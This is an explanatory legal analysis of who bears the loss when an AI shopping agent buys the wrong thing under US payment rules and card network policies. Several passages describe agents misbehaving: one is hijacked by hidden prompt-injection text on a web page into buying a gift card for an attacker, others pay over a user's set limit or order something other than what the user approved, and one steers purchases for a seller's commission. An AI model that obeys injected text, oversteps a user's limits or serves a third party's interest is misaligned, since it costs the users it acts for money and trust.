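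The 60-day deadline for reporting an unauthorized transfer also applies to an incorrect one. If a debit card holder misses it, the bank no longer has to follow the error procedure. Missing the deadline has milder consequences when the transfer was unauthorized, because the bank must still apply the limits on the consumer's liability before it makes her pay anything. Benton also notes that the law puts the burden of proof on the bank when the consumer says a transfer was unauthorized. This rule does little to help a consumer who admits that she placed the order.

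### The card networks' grounds for a dispute

Card network rules give debit card holders some of the protection that Regulation E does not. Redo's *Regulation E and what a debit card dispute actually means for merchants*, a guide for online shops, explains that merchants face a network chargeback whichever regulation governs the customer's rights against the bank. A debit card holder with a broken pump can therefore ask her bank to file a chargeback even though Regulation E gives her no claim.

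Visa's April 2024 rulebook lists nine grounds for consumer disputes, numbered 13.1 to 13.9. Four of them cover most problems with a one-time purchase:

- Merchandise or services not received (13.1): the cardholder has 120 days from the expected delivery date, up to a maximum of 540 days from the purchase.
- Not as described or defective (13.3): the 120 days run from the purchase or from the day the goods arrived, whichever is later.
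- Credit not processed (13.6): the 120 days run from the purchase or from the date on the refund receipt.
- Cancelled merchandise or services (13.7): the standard limit of 120 days applies.

These limits come from *Visa chargeback rules time limits thresholds*, a guide by the payment company Seamless Chex. Visa's *Updates and Clarifications to Dispute Rule Language* also gives 120 days from the last expected delivery date for goods that never came because the merchant went bankrupt. Issuers generally must wait 15 days before filing the first and third kinds of dispute, which gives a late parcel or refund time to arrive. The 540-day limit matters only for some delayed deliveries, such as pre-orders and travel, according to Chargeflow's *Stop BFCM chargebacks before they ship*.

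The remaining five grounds, which include misrepresentation and cash that a machine failed to dispense, are more specialized.

Visa's rules on quality are more generous to cardholders than Regulation Z's billing-error rule. Visa's *Not as Described or Defective Merchandise/Services, Condition 13.3* covers cardholders who simply dispute the quality of what they received. Justt, which advises merchants on chargebacks, says this ground overrides the shop's return policy, so a "no returns" notice doesn't protect a shop that sent a defective pump. But if a working pump matches its listing, failing to fit the buyer's dishwasher doesn't make it defective or misdescribed.

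Mastercard puts similar complaints under a single code, 4853, for cardholder disputes. It used to have a separate code, 4855, for goods that never came, but Redo's *The Mastercard chargeback reason codes a Shopify store actually sees* reports that this code no longer appears in Mastercard's guide of May 2026 and that such disputes now fall under 4853. Mastercard's *Chargeback Guide* (2022) has headings for unprocessed refunds, cancelled travel services, counterfeit goods, recurring charges and digital goods costing $25 or less. The last of these would not cover a $120 pump. According to the merchant guide *Mastercard Chargeback Reason Codes*, customers have 90 to 120 days to dispute a payment, depending on the grounds, with an outer limit of 540 days in some cases.

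Neither network lists choosing wrongly as a ground for a dispute, but the way the shop handles a return can give the buyer one. If the shop agrees to a refund and never pays it, she can use Visa's code for a credit not processed. If it refuses the return but never showed her its return policy in the way Visa's *Cancelled Merchandise/Services, Condition 13.7* requires, she may be able to use the code for cancelled merchandise. *Dispute resolution*, Visa's general advice to merchants, warns that a shop that doesn't disclose its return policy at the time of sale could be at a disadvantage if the customer tries to return the purchase.

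No dispute code fits what happened, so a buyer might be tempted to report the pump as "not as described." The shop could respond with the listing and her order, and would have a strong case.

### The shop's return policy

For most people who order the wrong thing, the practical remedy is to return it, whether they paid by credit or debit card. But neither Regulation E nor Regulation Z requires a shop to accept a return because the buyer made a mistake. The shop's policy determines how long buyers have to return an item, whether they can open the box and who pays the postage.

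Shops still have reasons to be accommodating. They can usually resell an unopened pump, and the payment processor Nuvei warns merchants that a chargeback may cost them extra fees. A shop has less reason to be flexible about a cake with someone's name on it or a ticket for a concert that has already taken place.

Return periods are often shorter than the deadlines for bank disputes. A buyer who goes to her bank first and waits for an answer may miss the shop's deadline, because a complaint to the bank doesn't extend it. If the mistake was hers, she should normally start with the shop.

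### One wrong pump, two cards

Suppose the woman orders the $120 pump on March 2 from a shop 900 miles away. It arrives on March 6 and matches its listing, but on March 20 she discovers it is for a different model of dishwasher. The shop accepts unopened returns for 30 days after delivery, so she has until April 5 to send it back.

If she paid by credit card, the charge appears on the statement the issuer sends on March 31. She could send the issuer a written notice of a billing error, which would have to arrive by May 30, and withhold the $120 during the investigation. But the issuer should find that the shop delivered what she ordered, and she would then have to pay. Raising a claim against the merchant would not help either, because the shop has broken no promise to her. If she misses the April 5 deadline, she probably has to keep the pump, unless the shop makes an exception.

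If she paid by debit card, the $120 has already left her account. She can still return the pump by April 5. Her bank also sends a statement on March 31, so she has until May 30 to report an error by phone or in writing. But the transfer was for the right amount and went to the right shop, so she has no error to report. She can ask for documents about the payment, which may help if she isn't sure whether she or the shop made the mistake.

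In this case, the choice of card makes almost no difference to who finally pays. Whether the shop is at fault matters much more. The table compares her own mistake with three things the shop might have done wrong, assuming she has a Visa card.

| What happened | Credit card: claim on the issuer under Regulation Z | Debit card: claim on the bank under Regulation E | Visa dispute, either card |
|---|---|---|---|
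| She ordered the wrong pump | None | None | None |
| The shop sent a different pump from the one she ordered | Billing error, written notice by May 30 | Generally none | Not as described, by July 4 |
| The shop took the pump back but never paid the promised refund | Claim against the merchant, if the distance condition is met and she hasn't yet paid the $120 | Generally none | Credit not processed, within 120 days of the date on the refund receipt |
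| The shop charged her $120 twice | Billing error, written notice by May 30 | Incorrect transfer, notice by May 30 | Duplicate charge, within 120 days |

If the shop sent a different pump, the credit card holder can keep her $120 while the issuer investigates, and the issuer must decide within 90 days. The debit card holder has to persuade her bank to file a chargeback and may have to wait for her money. The bank has little reason to persist if the shop contests it. According to Chargeflow, Visa has charged $600 for an arbitration ruling since April 2025, which is five times the price of the pump.

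## Where does each kind of agent error fall?

A buyer whose AI agent orders the wrong $120 pump can argue that she didn't choose it, which she couldn't argue if she had ordered it herself. How much that argument helps her depends on what went wrong, and courts have tested very little of this. As of November 2026, Chargeflow (2026) had found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents. A year earlier, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) noted that courts had yet to apply the general law of agency to autonomous AI. For now, the likely outcomes have to be inferred from rules written with human helpers in mind.

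### Seven kinds of error

Agent errors differ mainly in who or what caused them:

- A thief gets into the user's account with the agent provider, the company that runs the agent, and orders a $900 phone.
- A web page contains hidden text that the agent mistakes for an instruction, and the agent buys a $200 gift card for the attacker.
- The user sets a limit of $80 and the agent pays $160.
- The agent stays within its instructions and still chooses badly. FBT Gibbons imagines a user who asks for a replacement filter and gets the wrong one at double the price.
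- The agent buys the same thing twice or in the wrong quantity. Stern and Greenwood (2025), in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, give the example of 100 self-heating mugs instead of one.
- The user words the instruction badly, asking for a trip to "Paris" when the conference is in Paris, Texas, and the agent books France.
- The seller advertises a leather bag and sends a plastic one.

The table gives the likely result for a US consumer. "User's loss" means the user has no good claim against the bank, though the shop may still accept a return and the agent provider may owe the user something.

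| What went wrong | Debit card (Regulation E) | Credit card (Regulation Z) | Card network dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief uses the agent | Unauthorized, so the limits on the user's loss apply | Unauthorized, so the user owes at most $50 | Fraud |
| A web page hijacks the agent | Untested. Unauthorized if the attacker initiated the payment, but the user's loss if the user did | Untested, for the same reason | Fraud, if the issuer accepts that the cardholder took no part (untested) |
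| The agent breaks an explicit limit | Probably the user's loss, because the user furnished the card. Untested for a restricted token | Probably the user's loss, because the shop could assume that the agent had authority. Untested if the shop knew the limit | None, if the shop charged the agreed price |
| The agent stays within limits but picks badly | User's loss, because the agent had authority | Probably the user's loss. The argument that the user never accepted the goods is weak and untested | None |
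| The agent buys twice or in the wrong quantity | User's loss, unless the shop charged a single order twice, which is an incorrect transfer | User's loss, unless the shop charged a single order twice or should have noticed the mistake (the second is untested) | Duplicate charge, but only if the shop charged a single order twice |
| The user words the instruction badly | User's loss, because the agent read the instruction reasonably | User's loss, unless the shop had reason to know of the mistake (untested) | None |
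| The seller misdescribed the goods | Generally no claim | Billing error, or a claim against the merchant | Not as described |

Theft and misdescribed goods are the easiest cases because the agent hardly matters. A thief who shops through someone else's agent has no more authority than a thief with a stolen card. If a seller promises a leather bag and sends a plastic one, the goods are misdescribed whether a person or an agent ordered them.

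Hidden instructions on a web page, which security researchers call prompt injection, are much harder to classify. The user who asked for printer paper and paid for a gift card can say that the attacker initiated the payment, using the agent to do it. The bank can say that the user's own agent was deceived into paying, which makes the user more like the woman who sent $900 to a scammer's "safe" account. The user's argument seems better, because that woman decided to send the money and this user never decided to buy a gift card. But the bank can also point out that the official comments protect a consumer when a criminal obtains the access device by fraud, and an attacker who steers someone else's agent may never obtain it.

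If a seller wins the agent's business with fake reviews, the agent has still made the kind of purchase the user wanted, so it hasn't been hijacked in this sense. The user's complaint is that the goods don't match their description.

The result of a dispute over a duplicate charge depends on who caused the duplicate. Suppose the shop's checkout page freezes after accepting an order, and the agent tries again. The shop now has two orders, so it sends two parcels and correctly charges for each. A person might have checked for a confirmation email before trying again.

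### Is the software a "person"?

Software is neither a human being nor an organization, so it isn't a "person" who can initiate an unauthorized transfer under Regulation E. A bank can therefore argue that an agent is the user's tool and that the user initiated every payment it made, including those that broke her instructions.

A hacking case gives some support for this. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon, and Amazon sued to keep the assistant out. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the federal anti-hacking statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, read "whoever" to mean a person and held that the assistant, "however advanced", was a tool, so the user was the one accessing Amazon's site. By the same reasoning, the user of a purchasing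 agent would be the one making its payments.

The user can reply that the agent provider, as an organization, is a person under Regulation E and that it initiated the payment. The Ninth Circuit stressed that the user's own browser, not Perplexity's servers, communicated with Amazon. It left open whether a different design would change the result, and said it was not creating "a new legal regime" for AI agents. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) notes that agents increasingly run on their providers' servers. Wu agrees that agency law treats programs as instruments of the people who use them, but concludes that the company behind a program can hold authority and exceed it.

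For disputes about access to websites, Wu proposes asking whom the agent was acting for. The same test would help a user whose agent chose a worse filter because the seller paid the provider a commission. The Consumer Bankers Association also lists this risk. Agency law generally forbids agents to act for two parties at once without the principal's informed consent. However, people at the association's 2025 symposium disagreed about whether that law applies to software, since its definition of an agent assumes someone who can agree to act and owe duties of loyalty.

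Winning the argument about "person" isn't enough for the user. If the agent is her tool, she made the payment herself. If the provider made it, the bank will say that she furnished the provider with an access device, and Regulation E then makes her liable even if the provider exceeded her instructions. Calling the software an independent actor that isn't a person doesn't help her, because the definition requires a person to have initiated the transfer. To win, she has to show both that the provider made the payment and that she never furnished it with an access device.

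### Is a restricted token an access device?

There is little doubt that a user who types her debit card number into an agent's settings has furnished an access device. But some systems give the agent a token, which stands in for the card number and works only within set limits. FBT Gibbons describes one from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe that is valid for only one merchant and one cart total. The AI model never handles the card details.

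An access device must be something that "may be used by the consumer" to initiate transfers. The user never sees the token and couldn't use it herself, so she can argue that it isn't an access device. She can also cite the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*. Under that comment, a paper check is not an access device when a shop uses its account details to make a one-time electronic debit, although Regulation E still covers the payment. A token for one purchase at one shop serves much the same purpose as that check.

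The bank can answer that the last item in the definition, "other means of access", is broad, that the user did hand over her card when she enrolled it with the provider, and that she uses the token through her agent. The comparison with checks may not hold either, because checks, unlike payment tokens, have their own body of law. The rule on furnished devices makes people bear the risk of the helpers they choose, which seems as fair when the helper is a software company as when it is a brother who borrows a debit card.

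If the payment involved no access device, an unauthorized transfer would cost the user nothing as long as she reported it within 60 days of the statement. But the question will seldom arise with a well-designed token, because a token limited to $80 at one shop can't be used to pay $160 or to pay a different shop. The argument that a transfer was unauthorized is most useful when the agent breaks an instruction that the token doesn't enforce, such as "no leather". It doesn't help a user whose agent followed her instructions but chose badly, because that agent had actual authority.

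### When unwanted goods are a "benefit"

The condition that the consumer received no benefit is another obstacle for users, as *New Reg E Liability* (Lande, 2026) points out from the banks' side. If an agent told to buy one mug buys 100, the bank can argue that the user benefited because they now own 100 mugs of some value.

At least one court has read "benefit" broadly. In *Citibank v. Gifesman*, a 2001 Connecticut Appellate Court decision that the Consumer Bankers Association cites, a cardholder received $25 a month for letting someone else be a secondary user of his account. The court held that he couldn't call the charges unauthorized, even if a different person had made them, because he had benefited from the use.

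Gifesman wanted his $25, but a user with 100 unwanted mugs can say that they are a nuisance until someone collects them. If delivery alone counted as a benefit, a thief could defeat a victim's claim by sending them something cheap with every stolen payment. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model state law on electronic contracts, lets some buyers cancel mistaken purchases if they return the goods and haven't used or benefited from them. That implies that an unopened parcel isn't a benefit in itself. A court could take the same approach to card payments, so a sensible user would leave the boxes sealed and offer to return them at once.

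This wouldn't work for everything agents buy. Lande's example is an AI tool that orders 260 chicken nuggets, and anyone who eats them has benefited. It is also unclear whether a user who keeps the one mug she wanted and returns the other 99 loses her whole claim, because neither regulation's definition specifies the effect of a partial benefit.

### Limits that the shop or the bank knows about

A user whose agent overspends on a credit card also has to overcome apparent authority. The court in *Stieger* accepted that a limit the merchant knew about could protect the cardholder.

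Software makes it much easier to tell merchants about such limits. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses mandates, which are signed digital records of what the user allowed the agent to buy. A mandate can include a price limit, a preferred merchant or a requirement that the purchase be refundable. If an airline receives a mandate for refundable tickets only and sells the agent a nonrefundable one, it can hardly argue that the agent appeared to have authority to buy it.

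The airline might still argue that the agent confirmed the order, and that a seller may assume an agent has checked its own instructions. That argument would be stronger if the limit was in data that the airline's system had no reason to read. A limit that exists only in the agent's app doesn't help the user here, because the airline never saw it.

Telling the issuer about a limit is less reliable, because Regulation Z's official comments give clear effect only to a notice that ends someone's use of the card altogether. Regulation E gives no clear effect to a partial limit either. If an issuer offers a spending cap and then approves a payment above it, the user may have a better claim under the card agreement than under Regulation Z.

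### Taking back an agent's authority

Under Regulation E, a user who stops using an agent remains exposed to charges by its provider until she tells her bank that transfers by that person "are no longer authorized", in the wording reproduced in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*. If she only deletes the app and the provider then charges a card number it still holds, she can truthfully say that the provider no longer had her authority. She is probably still liable, because she furnished the card and hadn't notified the bank.

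Her notice should name the provider, because the regulation refers to transfers by a particular person. An instruction such as "no more shoes" probably isn't enough, since it leaves the provider free to buy other things.

The bank may also struggle to act on her notice. If the agent pays with her ordinary card number, its purchases can look just like her own, and the bank may have to replace the card. Mastercard's tokens link a specific agent to the consumer's account, according to the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, which should make it easier to cut off the agent without disabling the card. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, by the US law firm Goodwin, advises providers to let users narrow or withdraw an agent's authority easily, and to apply the change before the agent's next payment. A user who does either should still tell the bank.

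### Can the user cancel the contract?

State contract law offers another way to undo a purchase, against the seller instead of the bank. Stern and Greenwood report that 49 states have enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. Under section 14, software can form a contract even if no human reviewed what it did. An order from a user's agent can therefore bind the user as if she had placed it herself, unless another rule releases her from the contract.

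Section 10 lets some people cancel orders they placed by mistake. For example, a man wants one mug but types 100 on a shop's website, which takes the order without showing him a confirmation screen. He can cancel if he promptly tells the shop about the mistake, takes reasonable steps to return the mugs and hasn't benefited from them. The shop can't remove this right by contract, but it can avoid the problem by adding a confirmation screen. The rule is sensible because a shop assistant might query an order for 100 mugs, whereas a simple website would ship them.

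Stern and Greenwood think section 10 also lets a user reverse a mistaken purchase by their own agent if the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* takes a similar view. If they are right, a user whose agent bought 100 mugs without asking could send them back in almost every state, whatever the shop's return policy.

The text is against them because, in the Arizona State Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, as in the model law, the individual must have made the error "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person". A user who asked for one mug made no error, and the agent that bought 100 was working for her. The Act's official comment says that the right to cancel covers only human error. If a buyer's own computer turns an order for 100 widgets into one for 1,000, the comment calls this a "change",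 which the right does not cover.

The wider reading also has a practical problem. Section 10 puts the loss on the shop because the shop could have added a confirmation screen to its own website, but the shop can't add one to the buyer's agent.

A badly worded instruction fits the text better. If a user types 100 by mistake into an agent that another company runs, she has arguably made an error in dealing with another person's electronic agent. But the section also requires her to notify the "other person" who received the order and return the goods to them. That describes a seller with its own software, not a provider that passes the order to a shop. The argument would be much stronger against a retailer that offers its own shopping assistant.

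Another part of section 10 does cover machine errors. If the buyer and seller agreed to use a procedure for catching mistakes, and only the seller skipped it, the buyer can cancel an order that the procedure would have caught. A shop that agreed to check each order against the user's mandate but skipped the check could lose a sale this way. But shoppers rarely have such an agreement with a shop.

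Another Maryland law, reprinted in PocketLaw's *Electronic error*, has wider wording. It covers errors in a message that a consumer creates "using an information processing system", if nobody provided a reasonable way to catch them. That system could be the user's own agent. But the law is about software and other digital information, so it wouldn't cover a box of mugs.

When neither of section 10's special rules applies, the parties' contract and other law, including the ordinary law of mistake, govern the dispute. Stern and Greenwood set out the usual test for a mistake by one side. The mistake must concern a basic assumption behind the contract and materially harm the person who made it, and that person must not bear the risk of it. In addition, either the other side must have had reason to know of the mistake or the result must be too unjust for a court to enforce. In their Paris example,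 the user has a stronger case if the agent left the French hotel a note saying that she was coming for a conference in Paris, Texas.

An order for 100 self-heating mugs from a private home might also give a shop reason to suspect a mistake. The user's bigger problem is that a court could well decide that someone who sends an agent shopping unsupervised accepts the risk of mistakes, particularly if the provider said so in its terms.

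A buyer with a valid claim under any of these rules is better off having paid by credit card, because Regulation Z may let her raise the claim with her card issuer. A debit card holder generally has to pursue the shop herself.

### How settled is the law?

Lawyers disagree about how much these rules leave open. Goodwin calls the question of whether the user or the bank is responsible "largely settled". In its view, users who hand their credentials to a third party, human or AI, are responsible for what follows unless the bank breached its own security procedures or the users had told it that they had revoked the third party's authority.

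FBT Gibbons sees a gap in Regulation E, which classifies payments as authorized or unauthorized and has no category for a purchase by an agent that had permission to pay but bought the wrong thing. Like Goodwin, it expects the user with the wrong filter to lose, but it attributes this to a law designed for a "two-party world", not to a deliberate choice.

The Consumer Bankers Association is the least certain about the furnished-device rule. It calls the rule's application to AI agents "unclear, at best" and asks whether someone who authorizes an agent has provided an access device at all. The association has reason to stress the danger, since its member banks would pay if courts sided with users. Lande similarly warns banks that they may end up paying for agents' mistakes.

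Goodwin's reading is the most convincing when a user gives an agent an ordinary card number and then regrets what it bought. FBT Gibbons somewhat overstates the gap, because the official comment about a family member or co-worker who exceeds the consumer's permission deals with this kind of three-party problem and deliberately puts the loss on the consumer. But the comment was not written with non-human helpers in mind, or payment tokens that work for only one shopping cart. On those points, and on hijacked agents, the bankers' doubts are justified. Goodwin's answer will therefore settle fewer disputes as more agents pay with restricted tokens.

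### A $420 ticket with an unusable connection

Goodwin describes an agent that follows all of the user's instructions but books a connecting flight that leaves her only an hour to clear customs and recheck her bags. Suppose she asked for the cheapest flight home from Lisbon to Denver on June 12, with no more than one stop and for less than $450. The ticket costs $420, and she notices how short the connection is only after it is too late to cancel for free.

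She could argue, as Goodwin accepts, that any traveler wants a ticket that works, so the agent had no authority to buy one that didn't. But she left the choice of connection to the agent, and an agent that uses its discretion badly hasn't necessarily exceeded its authority.

Even if a court accepted the implied condition and found that her agent had broken a limit, she would still be liable for a debit card payment if she had furnished the agent with her card. To recover the $420 from her bank, she would have to show that the provider initiated the payment without authority, that it used a token that wasn't an access device, and that she got no benefit from the unused ticket. She has an argument for each point.

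If she paid by credit card, apparent authority would probably defeat a claim that the charge was unauthorized, because the airline saw valid card details and an ordinary booking. Goodwin thinks she has a better chance under Regulation Z's rule on services that the buyer did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. Goodwin also warns merchants that buyers will use this rule to dispute purchases they simply regret.

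She might have a complaint beyond regretting the purchase. If the airline sold both flights as one connecting itinerary, she can argue that it promised a connection that passengers could make. She can't argue this if the agent combined separate tickets from two airlines, because neither airline promised anything about the other's flight. She could also make the argument in a Visa dispute, claiming that the service was not as described. The airline would reply that it showed both flight times before the sale, which is a good answer even if only the agent read them.

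The user's remaining option is a claim against the agent provider. Goodwin considers this the real legal risk in agent payments, because the payment statutes don't settle what a provider owes a user when her instructions didn't cover the point in dispute. Under general agency law, the answer would depend on what she said, what the agent understood and what records exist. But she is unlikely to pursue a claim over $420. People at the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium doubted that many consumers would bring small claims against providers, given the legal costs and the arbitration clauses in most online terms. She would do much better if the provider had promised in advance to pay for this kind of mistake.

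## Who has agreed to pay for an agent's mistake?

American Express is the only big US card network that has promised to pay when an AI agent buys the wrong thing, but that promise did not appear to be in force by mid-November 2026. Visa's rules make the cardholder responsible. Mastercard has published nothing specific. OpenAI, whose agents now shop with users' credit cards, leaves refunds to shops and disputes to banks.

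### Visa's rule for agent providers

Visa released its framework for agent payments on April 18, 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a guide for merchants from the dispute-handling company Chargeflow, summarizes the rules as they stood in section 4.1.23 of Visa's rulebook of October 24.

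Before an agent provider stores a card or acts on instructions, it must obtain the cardholder's consent and check their identity. Each instruction needs an expiry date, so an order to buy headphones when the price falls can't stay open forever. The agent may buy only what meets the cardholder's criteria, and it must pay with a token. An order confirmation must stay available for at least 120 days, which matches the usual time limit for a fraud dispute but is shorter than the 540 days Visa allows for some late deliveries.

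Rule 4.1.23.10 then makes the cardholder responsible for any action the provider takes. TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed* quotes the rule's wording, "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction".

Under these two duties, if a user sets a limit of $80 and the agent pays $160, the provider has broken the rule about staying within the user's criteria, but the cardholder is still responsible for the payment. Visa can disqualify the provider from the program, but that doesn't return the extra $80. Chargeflow found no special procedure for such disputes and no guidance on how much weight an issuer should give the responsibility rule. Either may exist in the proprietary and security-related rules that Visa leaves out of the public edition.

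An issuer that refunded the user might try Visa's compliance process, because in this case someone did break a Visa rule. The issuer would first have to explain why it refunded a customer who is responsible under the same rules.

### Can Visa's rule override the law?

Visa's rules bind banks, so rule 4.1.23.10 can't by itself make a cardholder owe anything. A bank or an agent provider has to put that liability into a contract with the user. Visa seems to want this, because TinyFish lists the cardholder's acknowledgment of responsibility among Visa's requirements. Most users will probably give that acknowledgment by ticking a box when they set up the agent.

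A contract can't take away rights that federal law gives consumers. Read literally, Visa's rule might make a user pay for a $900 phone that a thief ordered through the user's agent, but the legal limits on losses from unauthorized payments would still apply.

If an agent overspends with a card the user gave it, the user probably bears the loss by law anyway, so Visa's rule changes little. The rule could matter more in untested cases, such as when a web page hijacks an agent or when a restricted token may not count as an access device. An issuer could present the acknowledgment as evidence that the user gave the provider authority. That evidence should be weak in a hijacking case, because a user who agrees to take responsibility for an agent's choices hasn't agreed to let a stranger direct it.

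Users have more to lose where Visa's protection goes beyond the law, as its zero-liability promise does. According to Evidora's *Agentic Commerce, June 2026* (2026), a blog post for merchants, Visa has publicly confirmed that zero liability applies to purchases by AI agents, even when the user had authorized the agent to shop. This claim is hard to reconcile with rule 4.1.23.10. Visa may have meant only that users keep the protection when a criminal misuses an agent, so it may not cover a user whose own agent bought the wrong headphones.

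### What American Express has promised

American Express announced its Agent Purchase Protection on April 14, 2026. In American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, the company undertakes to protect customers from charges related to "AI agent error", on these conditions:

- The customer uses a US credit card from one of two American Express companies.
- The agent is registered with American Express and works with its developer kit, called Agentic Commerce Experiences.
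- The agent has sent American Express a record of what the customer wanted, which the customer has authenticated. American Express calls this the purchase intent.
- The purchase deviates from that intent.
- The customer has started a return with the merchant, where a return is possible.

A successful claim covers the full price and other reasonable charges that result directly from the error, which could include return postage. Customers can still use the ordinary dispute process.

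These terms would help with several mistakes that the law leaves the user to pay for. An agent deviates from a clear instruction if it buys 100 mugs instead of one, or pays $160 when the limit is $80. The terms would also seem to cover a gift card that the agent bought because of hidden text on a web page.

But American Express may refuse a claim if the customer's request was subjective or impossible to verify, and it gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. A parent who asked for the best laptop under $500 for a 13-year-old could claim if the agent spent $650, but probably not if the laptop turned out to be slow. The traveler with an hour to change planes would also struggle to claim, because her $420 ticket met every condition she had stated. An agent that books a hotel in Paris, France, for someone who asked only for "Paris" has arguably followed the recorded request.

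American Express presumably wants this exclusion because it couldn't tell an agent's bad choice of laptop from a customer's change of mind. But people use agents partly to avoid specifying everything, and the less they specify, the less protection they would have.

The company also reserves the right to change the terms at any time and to suspend purchases by agents. It can't take away consumers' rights under Regulation Z by doing so.

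American Express worded the whole promise in the future tense and said that full terms and a list of registered agents would follow. The protection requires agents to be registered, but in April American Express hadn't finished the specifications for registering them. Its developer kit was first integrated on November 13, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, according to an American Express executive quoted in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026). It seems that no agent could have met all the conditions before then. Neither American Express's terms nor OpenAI's launch announcement gives a start date for the protection.

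### Mastercard relies on its ordinary rules

After Visa added a section on AI agents to its rules, FBT Gibbons pointed out that Mastercard's public processing rules don't mention them. Mastercard deals with agents through its Agent Pay program, which issues tokens tied to a registered agent and records what the buyer meant to buy. Chargeflow found nothing about disputes on the program's pages, and TinyFish reports that Mastercard, like Visa, has no reason code for agent purchases.

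In *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, Suresh, the head of agentic commerce at the payment processor Worldpay, says merchants accept Agent Pay under their existing card agreements. Suresh thinks these agreements handle fraud reasonably well. If the agent authenticates properly and pays with a valid token, the issuer generally bears the fraud loss, as it does for other authenticated payments. But no rule yet shifts the loss when an agent misunderstands an instruction or buys the wrong item.

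A Mastercard holder therefore has no promise like the one from American Express, but also isn't subject to a published rule like Visa's that makes the cardholder responsible. In practice this differs little from Visa, because the cardholder still needs a ground for a dispute and "my agent got it wrong" isn't one.

This gives users a reason to call a mistake fraud. Suresh warns merchants about customers who falsely claim that an agent "went rogue", and expects issuers to side with the cardholder if no signed record shows what the customer authorized. Worldpay serves merchants, so it has an interest in stressing their side. But the issuer also has a reason to doubt a fraud claim when the payment went through a network's agent program, because the issuer would usually bear the loss instead of the shop if the claim succeeded.

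Disputes also hurt shops that did nothing wrong. Visa monitors merchants that have at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in a month, if these exceed 1.5% of their online Visa sales. Disputes over agents' mistakes count like any others. Chargeflow gives the example of a shop where customers dispute 0.6% of ordinary orders and 6% of orders placed by agents. If agents placed 20% of the shop's orders, its overall dispute rate would be 1.68%. Chargeflow invented these figures, because nobody has published a real dispute rate for agent purchases, but they show why a shop might refund an agent's mistake even if it had no duty to.

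### ChatGPT Wallet and other providers' terms

ChatGPT Wallet lets OpenAI's agents, called dots, pay on ordinary shopping websites. When it launched on November 13, 2026, it was open only to adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States. It accepts US credit cards but not debit cards, according to Park's summary for Korean developers, *OpenAI, 에이전트가 실제 카드번호 없이 결제하는 ChatGPT Wallet 출시* (2026). Regulation Z therefore governs disputes over these purchases.

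A dot finds the product and fills in the order. The user then sees a screen with the merchant, items, total price, card and delivery details, and approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. The card network creates a token, and the dot pays with it. The approval covers only what was on the screen, and the dot has to ask again if an important detail changes before payment.

OpenAI does not offer to pay for mistakes. Under the ChatGPT Wallet terms, as Chargeflow reports them, OpenAI isn't the merchant and doesn't decide or fund refunds or chargebacks unless the law requires it, though it may share its records of a purchase. Users go to the shop for a refund and to their card issuer for a dispute. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents this as keeping "existing" card protections for eligible disputes. Those protections help when an item is defective, but they do little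 when the shop correctly fulfills an agent's mistaken order.

OpenAI's general terms for dots are stricter. According to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Service Terms*, they require users to give clear instructions, set suitable limits and monitor their agents, and make users liable for the transactions dots carry out. Like Visa's rule, these terms can't remove a cardholder's rights against the issuer under federal law. They would mainly make it harder to recover money from OpenAI.

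Each dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud, whereas the assistant in Amazon's case against Perplexity worked through the user's browser. This difference might make a user's claim that the provider, not the user, made the payment more convincing in court. The user would still have to overcome the argument that the agent had apparent authority.

Payment companies and shopping protocols also keep the agent provider out of the sale. Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* make users responsible for the purchases they make through its services, and merchants responsible for returns and refunds, except for some digital goods. Stripe provides the payment service here, not the agent. The shop also remains the seller under the Universal Commerce Protocol, a shared standard for agent shopping that Google and Shopify helped build, and under the protocol that OpenAI built with Stripe.

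A provider may still have agreed in a private contract to pay. Chargeflow suggests that merchants who deal directly with an agent platform could ask it to compensate them for agent errors. FBT Gibbons recommends similar clauses to banks, partly because AI companies generally don't have to test their models to the standards that apply to banks. Such a clause could move the loss from a merchant or bank to the provider, but it wouldn't necessarily give the user a right to a refund.

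### A pair of boots in the wrong size

Suppose a man asks his agent for black waterproof hiking boots in size 11 for less than $150. The agent orders size 10 for $140, and the shop sends size 10.

If the shop accepts returns, he can send the boots back and lose at most the postage. He should keep the order number, because a receipt for a token payment may show different last digits from his card. The table applies if the boots were a final sale, the shop disclosed this properly, and the shop contests any dispute.

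| How he pays | Who loses the $140 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Visa, through a registered agent that buys without asking | He does | Visa makes him responsible for the agent, and the boots match the order |
| Mastercard, through Agent Pay, without asking | He does | The ordinary dispute rules apply, and the boots match the order |
| American Express, before its protection begins | He does | He has only the ordinary dispute process |
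| American Express, with the protection it announced | American Express, at least at first | Size 10 deviates from his recorded request for size 11 |
| ChatGPT Wallet, after he approved a screen showing size 10 | He does, probably with any card | He approved the wrong size himself |
| ChatGPT Wallet, after he approved size 11 and the dot ordered size 10 | Probably he does, unless American Express's protection applies (untested) | The order went beyond his approval, but the shop saw a valid payment |

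Chargeflow is more pessimistic about the shop's chances. It advises merchants that they will lose a dispute over an agent's choice unless they can show that the order matched both the listing and the user's instructions. The shop could show only that the boots matched the listing. That should be enough under Visa's rule on goods that are not as described, because the shop described them correctly. The shop's position would be weaker if the agent had passed on the request for size 11 along with an order for size 10. The shop might also give up the $140 to avoid the work of contesting the dispute.

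American Express might not bear the final cost either. Its terms don't address whether it can take the money back from the merchant, and Suresh lists this among the questions the company has left open. If it can, the merchant would pay for an error it had no part in.

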